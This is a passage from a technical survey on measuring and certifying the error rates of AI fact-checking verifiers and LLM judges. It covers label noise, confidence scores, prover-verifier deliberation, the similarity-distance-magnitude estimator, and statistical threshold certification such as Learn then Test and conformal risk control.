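$$e=\frac{\text{apparent error rate}-r}{1-2r}$$

This correction requires knowing the label error rate *r* very precisely. The 6.7% estimate comes from 117 wrong labels among 1,749, so sampling error alone means *r* could be between about 5.5% and 7.9%. With an apparent error rate of 7.6%, the verifier's true error rate could then be between zero and 2.3%. Labels of this quality can show that a verifier errs less than 10% of the time, but not that it errs less than 1% of the time.

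The verifier's errors may also not be independent of the annotators' errors. If both mislabel the same difficult sentences in the same way, the verifier will look more accurate than it is. In the worst case, a verifier that made exactly the same errors as the annotators, on the mislabelled 6.7%, would appear perfect. Training a verifier on labels from the same source makes shared errors more likely.

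Removing ambiguous claims, as in ClearFacts, gives a bound that applies only to clear claims, but a system can't easily tell in advance whether a new claim is clear. An envelope for all claims has to include the ambiguous ones and the rule for labelling them.

### Experts as labellers and auditors

Expert labels can also be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check claims in long research reports that AI agents had written on questions in the students' own specialities. Among these claims, the researchers hid some with known answers, and made about four in five of the hidden claims false by introducing a realistic error into a true sentence. Without AI help, the students judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

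The experts then went through three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent gave its verdict and evidence on the claims, and the experts decided whether to change their labels. They didn't know how good the agents were. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

In the first round, a correct agent led the expert to change a wrong label on 22.4% of the hidden claims. On 2.8%, a wrong agent misled an expert who had been right, while on 13.3% the expert resisted a wrong agent. Some of the improvement may come from the same experts reviewing the same claims again. The audits took only about a third of the total expert time.

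Still, labels that are 90.9% accurate contain a larger share of errors than the labels ClearFacts started with, though the task here is harder. The hidden claims were mostly deliberate errors, so the figure may not apply to ordinary claims. But there is no evidence here that expert labels on such reports could support an error-rate bound of a few percent.

Huang and colleagues also tested their verifier on existing benchmarks and had its disagreements with the labels re-examined. For Factcheck-Bench, the experts re-annotated these cases without seeing the original labels, and the verifier's estimated accuracy rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, rechecking the disagreements against the supplied evidence raised it from 84.6% to 94.7%. Much of the apparent verifier error therefore came from wrong, ambiguous or disputable labels.

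These corrected figures probably overstate verifier performance. Re-examining only the disagreements can raise a verifier's score but cannot lower it, because cases where the verifier and the label are wrong in the same way still count as correct.

### Using models to find label errors

The same selective checking may have biased ClearFacts' ranking of verifiers. Its researchers looked for wrong labels only where at least one of four large models disagreed with the label. They were therefore likely to find wrong labels that counted against those models, but a wrong label that all four agreed with stayed in the data, and MiniCheck was marked wrong if it disagreed. This would favour verifiers that resemble the four models and could explain part of MiniCheck's fall from second place to fifth. The annotators also read a model's explanation before deciding, which may have swayed them.

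Seo, Han and colleagues took two main precautions. People made the final decision on every label, with two annotators per claim and a second look at many disagreements. The researchers also excluded from the ranking the four models used to find labels for review. But the ranking could still favor models similar to those four, because o1 comes from the same developer as o3-mini and GPT-4o, and two of the ranked Llama models are close relatives of Llama 3.1 405B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has no such relative among the four, kept first place and gained more from the label corrections than MiniCheck did, which suggests that similarity between models doesn't fully explain the results.

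The very low scores on GrayFacts call for similar caution. For example, o1 scored 9.4 against the original labels, compared with 30.9 for MiniCheck. Seo, Han and colleagues suggest that datasets differ in how they treat ambiguous claims. However, a claim could enter GrayFacts only if a large model had already disagreed with its label, so this selection partly explains the low scores of similar models.

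Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could gradually adapt the *DeepFact* benchmark to the reasoning or search habits of the models that propose the updates. They plan to let AI agents handle most future audits, but experts will re-audit the benchmark whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of its verdicts. The hidden claims will continue to provide a check that doesn't depend on agreement between models.

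A team can address the bias more directly by relabelling all the cases where the verifier and the label disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree. If 299 random agreements contain no shared mistakes, the Clopper–Pearson calculation bounds such mistakes at 1% of agreements. The new labels must be much more accurate than the old ones for this to work, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling can miss errors or introduce new ones. Mixing in claims with known answers, as in *DeepFact*, lets the team measure how often the relabelling is wrong.

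## Telling whether a new input lies inside the envelope

A deployed verifier receives inputs without labels. A system can measure properties such as document length and screen out inputs unlike those in the calibration set, but screening doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones among similar inputs. For that, the system needs a score for each verdict, so it can act on the high-scoring ones and abstain on the rest.

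Researchers usually assess such a score by its AUC, which here is the chance that a random correct verdict scores higher than a random wrong one. The AUC measures only ranking, so finding the error rate above a particular threshold still requires labelled examples.

### The verifier's output probability

The simplest score is the probability that the verifier assigns to its own verdict. For a judge, this is the probability of the word "yes" or "no" in its output. *VERDI* found that this probability barely varied when GPT-4.1-mini wrote an analysis and then a verdict in a fixed format. At least 99.4% of the verdicts had a probability above 0.999. The analysis probably determines the verdict before the model writes it, so the final word is easy to predict even when the analysis is wrong.

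The probability was more useful in internal tests at Indeed, the job-search company behind *VERDI*. Its AUC was 0.91 when the judge decided whether a text made any claims about an applicant, and 0.72 when it decided whether those claims were accurate. But with three Qwen3.5 models on public benchmarks, the AUC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones. Many teams can't get output probabilities. As of March 2026, Anthropic didn't provide them, and OpenAI withheld them for its reasoning models when reasoning was on.

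Typed decision models choose among options that the caller supplies and return a probability for each. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited two of them on identifying what users want from a voice assistant. The probabilities ranked answers well, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.96. But Jev, a commercial model, gave 728 Portuguese answers a probability of 1.00, and 4 of them were wrong. Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean 0.995, which implies about four errors in 728 answers. That probability describes the group, however, and nothing distinguished the four wrong answers from the other 724.

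Changes in the input caused bigger problems. Brom and Weigang set thresholds on English requests so that at least 95% of accepted answers would be right. Jev met this target in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the requests. Its average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.03 or less in every language, so a routine calibration check would have given little warning.

Ordinary typing errors had a similar effect. A fine-tuned version of Laya, the open model in the audit, fell from 97.3% to 93.9% accuracy on Portuguese requests with typos, missing accents and swapped words. Thresholds set on clean text then missed the 95% target in nearly every trial. In a search for the most damaging typos, one typo changed 27.5% of 200 decisions and three changed 77.5%. The changed decisions had a median probability of 0.9999 before the typos were added.

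These tests didn't involve entailment, so their error rates don't carry over to it. But they show that a high output probability is weak evidence that an input resembles the calibration set.

### Agreement between runs and between judges

Another score is how often the model's results agree across several runs. *VERDI* compared this score with others for GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on news summaries (SummEval) and on claims paired with Wikipedia evidence (FEVER).

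| Score | Judge runs | AUC, SummEval | AUC, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 1 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Length of the analysis | 1 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Agreement between runs | 5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| *VERDI*'s combined score | 1 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The agreement figures come from samples of 500 verdicts. On the same SummEval sample, the combined score had an AUC of 0.67, so its advantage there was negligible.

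The number of runs affects how well agreement between them predicts a correct answer. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Eight runs all agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right, 29 percentage points more than for the rest. A method that compared an answer with one further sample classed 93% of the answers as stable, because Sonnet usually picks the same option twice, even when it is wrong. Only 82.6% of these stable answers were right, hardly more than the 82.3% for all questions.

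Agreement between different judges has a similar weakness, because judges may share training data and biases. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a panel's majority verdict is wrong, without using labels. The panel chooses between two options, such as two answers to a question. A statistical model predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' responses, and three signals follow:

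- Uncertainty is high when the average prediction is close to 50%.
- Mismatch is high when the judges' own probabilities differ from the predictions, or when the judges themselves are unsure.
- Sensitivity is high when the model predicts that swapping the two answers, or changing the judging criteria, would move the probabilities a lot.

Ba and colleagues convert each signal to a percentile *z* between 0 and 1, using an unlabelled reference set, and combine the three:

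$$\text{risk}=1-\big[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\big]^{1/3}$$

One very high percentile is enough to produce a high risk. In one case from Chatbot Arena, every judge preferred the answer that people had voted against. Uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable, but sensitivity was at the top of its range, which gave a risk of 0.967.

On Chatbot Arena, the majority verdict was wrong for 34% of items, but for only 19.5% of the half with the lowest estimated risk. The error rate in the safer half was 25.2% when items were ranked by how evenly the judges' votes split, and 22.9% when they were ranked by the judges' average probability. HaluEval, the test closest to document checking, had no swapped versions and so provided no sensitivity signal. The error rate in its safer half was 7.9%, only slightly below the 8.1% from ranking by average probability.

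The method adds most when the votes can't distinguish between items. Among items with the same pattern of votes, any score based only on votes has an AUC of 0.5, but the risk score averaged 0.69. But the score needs the judges' output probabilities, and its percentiles are not error rates. Nearly one in five of the "safer" Chatbot Arena verdicts was still wrong.

### Consistency between reasoning and verdict

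A judge sometimes reaches a verdict that contradicts its own analysis. *VERDI* measures this with an alignment score, the share of reasoning steps whose conclusions agree with the final verdict. It also measures how one-sided the findings on individual claims are and how much of the judge's quoted text appears in the source. A logistic regression fitted to labelled verdicts combines these measures with simple counts, such as the number of words like "not" or "however".

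On FEVER, 95% of the judge's errors had an output probability above 0.999. *VERDI* reports that low alignment between the judge's verdict and its own reasoning identified 43%, and that 59% of errors had an alignment of at least 0.8. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the 43% is probably a share of the errors with probabilities above 0.999, not of all errors. Out of 100 errors, 95 would then have probabilities above 0.999, about 41 of those 95 would have low alignment, and 59 of the 100 would have high alignment. *VERDI* doesn't report the number of errors, so the precision of these percentages is unknown.

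The 43% also leaves out false alarms. Alignment alone had an AUC of only 0.53 on FEVER. If alignment were only high or low, catching 41% of the errors at that AUC would mean also flagging about 35% of the correct verdicts.

Sound reasoning can easily have low alignment. In an example from *VERDI*, a judge checks three claims about a job applicant, finds only two in the résumé, and rightly rejects the text. Only one of the three steps points towards rejection, so by definition the alignment should be one third, although the example gives two thirds.

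On FEVER, counting negative words in the analysis gave an AUC of 0.72, almost as good as the full combined score. Most of the combined score's success there therefore seems to come from something other than consistency. If the judge errs more often in one direction, the word count may work largely because it reflects which verdict the judge gave.

The combined score can still be useful within one application. GPT-5.4-mini was 83.7% accurate at checking job details in Indeed's generated texts. Having people review the 22.9% of verdicts with the lowest scores would have caught 87.7% of the errors and left the other verdicts 97.1% accurate. These results use the best threshold for that data, so results on new data would probably be somewhat worse. The score may not carry over to another application, since its AUC fell to 0.52 when *VERDI* fitted the regression to Indeed's data and applied it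 to SummEval.

### Prover–verifier deliberation

A system can also test an argument by challenging it. In a protocol by Sedoc and colleagues, one model, the prover, answers a question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim, which the prover must then defend or revise. The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts the argument and the prover never changed the answer. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

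| Prover | Verifier | Answers trusted | Trusted answers right | Other answers right | Right answers trusted | Wrong answers trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 84% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% | 78% | 29% |

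A verifier that accepts any confident reply does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because both pass at nearly the same rate. In the clearest case, Sonnet played both verifier and answerer in a single response, and it accepted every answer until the prompt required at least one challenge.

Sedoc and colleagues use Flash-Lite as their example of a verifier that is too lenient, because the answers it accepted were only 6.6 points more accurate than the others. The counts behind the table suggest that it was instead too strict with right answers. The prover, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave only 11 wrong answers, and the protocol withheld 8 of them, but it also withheld 78 right ones. Flash-Lite's Youden index was 0.31, almost the same as Haiku's 0.32, even though Haiku's accepted answers were 32 points more accurate than the rest. The difference in accuracy between accepted and other answers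 depends heavily on how often the prover is right, so it is a poor way to compare verifiers that check different provers.

Haiku gave no useful signal on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions. Only 15.2% of the trusted answers from Sonnet were right, 7.1 points lower than the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it partly recognised and accepted what it couldn't assess. A team would need labelled questions from the new subject to notice this collapse, because it shows up only when comparing the accuracy of the two groups, although Sedoc and colleagues describe it as a warning sign that requires no known answers.

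On GPQA Diamond, deliberation used less compute than eight runs. A version that required at least one challenge took about six model calls per question and marked 65% of the answers as trusted, and 89.9% of those were right. The eight runs agreed on a larger share of questions, and the answers they agreed on were right slightly more often. The two methods caught partly different errors, so using both is better than using either alone. When the runs agreed and the verifier also accepted the answer, 96.3% of the answers were right.

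### The similarity-distance-magnitude estimator

The scores above depend on what models produce for the new input. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) adds a comparison with labelled examples. The method keeps the underlying language model fixed and trains a small network on the model's internal activations to produce a short vector and a predicted label for each input. Inputs that the network treats alike have vectors that are close together.

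Similarity, *q*, measures whether the model was right about the training examples most similar to the new input. Starting with the nearest, the estimator counts examples until it reaches one that the model got wrong or that has a different predicted label from the new input. If that is the nearest example, *q* is zero.

Distance, *d*, measures whether the new input is unusually far from the training examples. The estimator finds the gap between the input and the nearest training example, then calculates the share of calibration examples that had a larger gap. It does this separately for each true label and uses the lowest share as *d*. A *d* close to 1 means the input is very close to the training examples, and 0 means it is farther away than any calibration example.

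Magnitude is the network's raw score for each label, *z*. Ordinary classifiers turn these raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The estimator replaces *e* with 2 + *q* and multiplies each score by *d*:

$$\text{SDM}_i=\frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{\,d\,z_c}}$$

The calculation below uses invented values for a two-label verifier whose predicted label leads by 2 in raw score. Softmax would give that label a probability of 0.88 in every row.

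| Similarity *q* | Distance *d* | SDM score for the predicted label | Rescaled similarity *q*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 0.9999 | 98 |
| 98 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 66 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

The last column combines all three quantities into one number, which the estimator uses to define a region:

$$q'=\min\!\big(q,\,(2+q)^{\text{SDM}_{\hat y}}\big)$$

Here SDM with the subscript *ŷ* is the score for the predicted label. An input whose nearest neighbour fails has a *q*′ of zero, so it cannot be in the region.

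To find the high-reliability region for a 95% target, the estimator tries each value of *q*′ in the calibration set as a cutoff, starting with the lowest. It keeps the calibration examples at or above the cutoff. For each true label, it sets a threshold at the SDM score that about 95% of the label's remaining examples reach. If every threshold is at least 0.95, the search stops. Otherwise it moves to a higher cutoff, which leaves fewer but more familiar examples. A new input lies inside the region if its *q*′ reaches the final cutoff and its SDM score reaches the threshold for its predicted label. The system abstains on all other inputs.

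Sometimes no cutoff meets the target, and the system then abstains on every input. Schmaltz interprets this as a sign that the model is too weak or the data are insufficient for that target. The remedies are a stronger model, more or better data, or a lower target.

This happened with Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, on a task of classifying single statements as true or false. The search found no region at a 95% target but found one at 94%. That region contained 46% of the calibration examples, and 99% of the verdicts on them were right. So the search can find no region even when some groups of inputs are reliable. Accepting every SDM score of at least 0.95 would have covered 73% of the calibration examples with 96% accuracy, but without the search's check on each label.

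The 94% region was much smaller on the test set, whose 245 statements came from a different source. It contained about 47 of them. All of the roughly 37 "true" verdicts in it were correct, but two of the ten or so "false" verdicts were wrong. This isn't strong evidence that the region failed, because a verifier with an error rate of 6% would make at least two errors in ten about 12% of the time.

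The estimator's main strength is that it abstains when inputs change. Schmaltz trained it on film reviews using Phi-3.5, a small language model, and then tested it on social media posts. On new film reviews, the region covered about 68% of the inputs with 99% accuracy. On the posts, it covered less than 1%. The few verdicts it gave were right, but it left almost all the posts without one. A threshold of 0.95 on Phi-3.5's ordinary output probability accepted 96% of the posts, with 78% accuracy.

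None of these tests involved checking claims against documents. The estimator also needs a model's internal activations. If the model is closed, a second, open model would have to read its output and supply activations instead. The estimator also can't detect a change in what counts as correct. If a team adopts a stricter rule for when a document supports a claim, old examples with outdated labels will still look like close and reliable matches.

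An earlier paper, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025), proposed using such estimates to check other models. A language model would read another model's input and output and estimate whether the output is right. If the estimate fell outside the high-reliability region, the system would retrieve more information, split up the task, or eventually ask a person.

### Errors that look familiar and consistent

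A score built from a verifier's own behaviour cannot flag an error when the verifier behaves just as it does when it is right. For example, an entailment model that has learned to ignore hedging accepts the claim that a drug reduces pain when the document says only that the drug may reduce pain. The model may give this verdict a very high probability and repeat it on every run. A judge with the same flaw could quote the sentence accurately and give an analysis that agrees with its verdict.

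Labelled examples help only if they include similar mistakes. If the training set contains hedged sentences that the model misclassified, a new hedged sentence may be closest to those and get a similarity of zero. Without such examples, its nearest neighbours may be plain statements that the model classified correctly, and the new input will seem to lie well inside the region. The vectors come from the model's own activations, so if the model is insensitive to hedging, they may barely distinguish hedged sentences from plain ones.

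Combining scores removes some of these errors, but not all. On GPQA Diamond, 107 answers had eight matching runs and an argument that the verifier accepted, but four of them were wrong. Ba and colleagues also warn against treating a low risk score as a guarantee, especially when judges share systematic errors. To estimate how common such errors are, a team has to label a random sample of the verdicts that its scores mark as safe. Certifying a threshold requires the same kind of labels.

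## Certifying a threshold for accepting verdicts

In selective prediction, a system acts on a verdict only when the verdict's score reaches a threshold, and abstains otherwise. A stricter threshold usually lowers both the error rate among accepted verdicts and the coverage, which is the share of verdicts accepted. To certify a threshold, a team uses labelled cases to show, with a stated confidence, that this error rate is low enough.

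An accepted verdict here is one the system acts on, so a verifier's rejection of a claim can be an accepted verdict too. For a threshold *t*, the error rate among accepted verdicts (the selective risk) is

$$R(t)=\Pr(\text{verdict is wrong}\mid \text{score}\ge t)$$

The team wants a threshold *t̂* that satisfies

$$\Pr\big[R(\hat t)\le\alpha\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

The outer probability is over the random draw of the calibration set, which determines *t̂*. If α and δ are both 5% and many teams follow the same procedure with their own calibration sets, at most one team in twenty would get a threshold whose true error rate is above 5%.

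This error rate combines false acceptances and false rejections, so a low overall rate can hide a high error rate for one type of verdict. Suppose 90% of the verdicts that pass the threshold accept the output and are wrong 1% of the time, while the other 10% reject it and are wrong 41% of the time. The overall error rate is then 5%. A team that needs to limit the share of bad outputs among those its verifier accepts should calibrate on those outputs alone.

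### Searching for a threshold

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. But teams seldom know the right threshold beforehand, so they try several and, of those that pass, keep the one with the most coverage.

Suppose a judge's score doesn't help separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, and the true error rate among accepted verdicts is just above 5% at every threshold. The team tries three thresholds, which accept the 59, 93 and 124 highest-scoring verdicts in the calibration set. To pass a 5% bound at 95% confidence, the three sets can contain at most zero, one and two errors respectively. Each threshold has just under a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is 9.3%. Trying more thresholds raises that chance further.

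*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats this as multiple hypothesis testing. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis is that the error rate exceeds α, and the team may use the threshold only after rejecting that hypothesis on the calibration data. The Bonferroni correction, which divides δ among the candidates, works for any set of thresholds but is stricter than necessary when there are hundreds, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same verdicts.

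Fixed-sequence testing tests each threshold at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them. The team chooses an order before looking at the labels, normally from the strictest threshold to the loosest. It tests the thresholds in that order, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed. This procedure can certify a threshold with too high an error rate only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

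The counts below are invented, for a calibration set of 400 verdicts and a 5% target at 95% confidence.

| Score threshold | Verdicts accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 0 | 0% | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| 0.90 | 220 | 6 | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 0.80 | 320 | 9 | 2.8% | 4.9% |

The thresholds 0.99 and 0.95 pass, and the scan stops when 0.90 fails, so the certified threshold is 0.95, with 37.5% coverage. A threshold of 0.80 offers 80% coverage and would have passed if it had been the only candidate, but it is not certified because the scan never reaches it.

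The Bonferroni correction certifies none of the four thresholds here, because each would have to pass at 98.75% confidence, and even the two strictest have upper limits of 5.3% at that level. With fixed-sequence testing, however, one unlucky failure near the start ends the scan. *Learn then Test* includes a compromise that starts the scan at several points and divides δ among them.

### Where the scan should start

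The strictest possible threshold accepts only one verdict. If that verdict is right, the 95% upper limit on the error rate, *U*, solves 1 − *U* = 0.05, so *U* = 0.95. A scan that begins there fails at its first step for any target error rate below 95%, however good the verifier is.

The scan therefore has to start with a larger set. In an image classification test with a 15% target error rate and 90% confidence, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 cases. That minimum suited their target, since 25 cases can include one error and still pass. It would be far too low for a 5% target at 95% confidence, because even 25 error-free cases give an upper limit of 11.3% on the error rate.

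Starting at 59 cases, the smallest number that can pass the stricter test, allows no errors. A verifier with a true error rate of 1% would fail that test 45% of the time. Starting at 124 cases allows two errors, and the same verifier would fail 13% of the time. The team can use the scores, but not the labels, to decide where to start.

### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied fixed-sequence testing to judges that choose the better of two texts, counting a verdict as an error when it disagreed with the human preference. To measure a judge's confidence, the paper gave it examples of one annotator's choices, asked for a verdict, and repeated this for five annotators. Confidence is the average probability of a verdict across these simulated annotators, which is high when they agree.

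The system tried cheap judges before expensive ones. Mistral-7B judged each pair first. Pairs on which its confidence was too low went to GPT-3.5, and those still unresolved went to GPT-4. Each judge had its own threshold and was allotted a third of δ. If each judge's error rate on the verdicts it gives is at most α, so is the whole cascade's.

With δ at 10%, at least 90% of calibration draws should give a cascade that meets the target. Jung and colleagues checked this on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with about 400 or 500 calibration examples per split. The table compares the cascade with GPT-4 alone, set to the loosest threshold whose observed error rate met the target.

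| Dataset and target agreement | GPT-4 alone: runs meeting target | Coverage | Cascade: runs meeting target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR), 90% | 47.5% | 57.7% | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 54.4% | 60.9% | 91.0% | 63.2% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 90.2% | 42.6% |

A threshold whose observed error rate barely meets the target has roughly an even chance of missing that target on new data. The cascade was much more reliable at almost the same coverage, but it also used different judges, so the table doesn't isolate the statistical test's effect on coverage.

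The certificate covers agreement with people, who disagree among themselves. On Chatbot Arena, annotators agreed with the majority choice 90% of the time on pairs the system judged and 82% of the time on pairs where it abstained. The system was therefore abstaining partly on questions without a clear answer, which is sensible but different from detecting its own mistakes.

*SCOPE* (2026) also bounds the error rate among accepted verdicts on pairs of answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to judges choosing among more than two candidates.

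### Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain

Many verifiers have to decide whether a single answer is correct without a reference answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives the judge two attempts. The judge first relies on its own knowledge, and the system accepts the verdict if the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold. If not, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a separate threshold, and otherwise abstains.

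The uncertainty score is the entropy of the judge's probabilities for "true" and "false", which is highest when the two are equal. Badshah and colleagues tested four judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on two models' answers to questions from four datasets. They used 2,000 questions from each dataset, half for calibration and half for testing, and set δ to 5%.

The chosen pair of thresholds was the one that accepted the most calibration verdicts while keeping the Clopper–Pearson limit at or below α. In all 32 combinations of judge, answer model and dataset, the average test error was at or below the target. Retrieval raised coverage sharply. The table shows coverage when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers.

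| Dataset | No retrieval, 20% target | With retrieval, 20% target | Corrected for the search, 20% target | With retrieval, 10% target | Corrected for the search, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% | 63% | 1% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% | 4% | 0% |

The corrected columns matter most for a performance envelope because only the corrected variant has a proven guarantee for the thresholds it selects. Badshah and colleagues prove their guarantee for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their main results use the best pair found by searching the calibration data. A calibration set of 1,000 cases can produce up to a million pairs, and the corrected variant applies a Bonferroni correction across all the pairs.

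With a million pairs, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of error-free cases needed to certify a 5% error rate from 59 to 328. At a 5% target, the corrected coverage was zero on all four datasets. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is very loose because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts, and that the best valid coverage is much closer to the uncorrected figures. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. Using separate data to choose a short, fixed sequence of pairs, as *Learn then Test* allows, could recover some of the lost coverage.

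The guarantee concerns how many calibration draws lead to an error rate above the target, so good average error rates are not enough to show that it holds. On PopQA at a 10% target, the average test error was 9%, and the reported spread across splits was generally one to two points. Some splits probably exceeded 10%, though chance variation in the test halves would account for part of that.

Coverage can also reach 100% simply because the error target is loose. With retrieval, Qwen3-8B was wrong on 16% of its TriviaQA verdicts and 12% of its PopQA verdicts, so accepting every verdict would already meet a 20% error target.

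On HotpotQA, most of the extra coverage seems to come from switching to the retrieval prompt, although Badshah and colleagues attribute their gains to retrieved evidence. When they ran that prompt with the space for search results left empty, coverage at a 20% target rose from 5% to 57%. Real search results raised it to 74%. At a 10% target, the empty prompt had higher coverage than the full system, 9% against 4%.

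The labels are another weak point. They came from Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference answer, and no person checked the verdicts. The error rates therefore measure disagreement with another small model, and the true error rate could be higher than the certified one if that model and the judge make the same mistakes. This is a reasonable worry when both are Qwen models.

The labelling rule also greatly affects coverage. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 15% target on NQ-Open, coverage was 56% with the model's labels and zero with exact string matching. String matching marks many correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so the judge seems to make more errors.

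A better uncertainty score helps without weakening the statistical argument, as long as its training data is kept separate from the calibration data. Badshah and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter to predict when Qwen3-8B's verdicts were right. On HotpotQA at a 10% target, uncorrected coverage rose from 4% to 44%.

### When no useful threshold exists

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much a system must abstain to meet a target. Let μ be the error rate when the system accepts everything. If μ is above α, the system has to abstain on at least this share of inputs:

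$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

For example, suppose a verifier gives 100 verdicts, 30 of them wrong, and the target error rate among accepted verdicts is 10%. At best, the system can accept all 70 correct verdicts and 7 wrong ones, because 8 wrong out of 78 is more than 10%. It therefore abstains on at least 23 cases, which matches the formula's 22.2% rounded up to a whole case.

This minimum assumes a score that ranks every right verdict above every wrong one. With a useless score, the error rate is μ at every threshold, so a verifier with μ above α can meet the target only by abstaining on everything. Real scores fall between these two extremes. A team can estimate μ from a labelled sample before building anything else, to rule out hopeless cases quickly. In Kotte's tests, language models answered 80% of the NQ-Open questions wrongly on average, so a 10% target required abstaining on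 at least 78% of them.

The third obstacle is a lack of calibration data. A threshold can't be certified if too few calibration cases lie above it, even when the verifier and its score are good.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. At strict targets, the three statistical bounds he compared certified only 51, 72 and 80 of them. The same arithmetic applies to a verifier's verdicts, although the models he tested weren't acting as verifiers.

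Those counts partly reflect the choice of bounds. Hoeffding's, the weakest of the three, ignores how much the errors vary. For a 10% target at 90% confidence, it needs 150 error-free cases, while the exact binomial bound needs 22. Kotte's scans could also start with as few as 20 accepted cases, too few for Hoeffding's bound to certify any target below 27%. Starting with more cases and using exact bounds might certify more of the tasks with simple right or wrong answers, but could not help where the error rate is far above the target and the score is poor.

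### Control on average over calibration sets

Some guarantees control the expected error instead of limiting the chance of a bad threshold. Conformal risk control is the best-known example, and Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives its standard form. Let *L*ᵢ(*t*) be the loss on calibration case *i* at threshold *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

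$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(t)+1\right)\le\alpha$$

The extra 1 stands for the new case, whose loss is unknown and could be as high as 1. The procedure guarantees that the expected loss on a new case is at most α, where the expectation is over both the new case and the calibration set.

An average like this allows error rates to vary widely between calibration sets. If half of all calibration sets led to an error rate of 2% and the other half to 8%, a 5% target would hold in expectation. Yet a team with one calibration set would have an even chance of running a system that errs 8% of the time. A high-probability guarantee with δ at 5% would rule this out.

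Control in expectation needs less data than a high-probability bound. With no observed losses, 19 cases are enough for a 5% target, compared with 59 for a bound at 95% confidence. Control in expectation suits an organisation that calibrates many separate systems and cares about their combined error rate. A performance envelope describes one verifier in one system, so it needs the high-probability bound.

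The standard method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The rate of accepted errors among all inputs has this property, because a stricter threshold can't add accepted errors. But the error rate among accepted verdicts can rise. For example, if 4 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct ones, the error rate rises from 4% to 5%.

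The share of all inputs that lead to an accepted wrong verdict can be very different from the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. If a system receives 1,000 inputs, accepts 100 verdicts and gets 30 of those wrong, the first rate is 3% and the second is 30%. It is therefore important to know which rate a conformal guarantee covers.

Angelopoulos extends expectation control to the error rate among accepted verdicts, with a penalty for unstable thresholds. Let *K* be the largest number of places by which the chosen threshold moves, in the ranking of cases by confidence, when one case drops out of the data. The error rate among accepted verdicts is then at most

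$$\alpha+\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

With α at 5%, 1,000 calibration cases and an average *K* of 5, the bound is just under 6%. *K* tends to be small when the score ranks verdicts well, and a team can estimate *K* by resampling its data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a related result for a search over a fixed list of settings. The excess risk from the search grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings and shrinks as the calibration set grows.

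### Errors concentrated in one group

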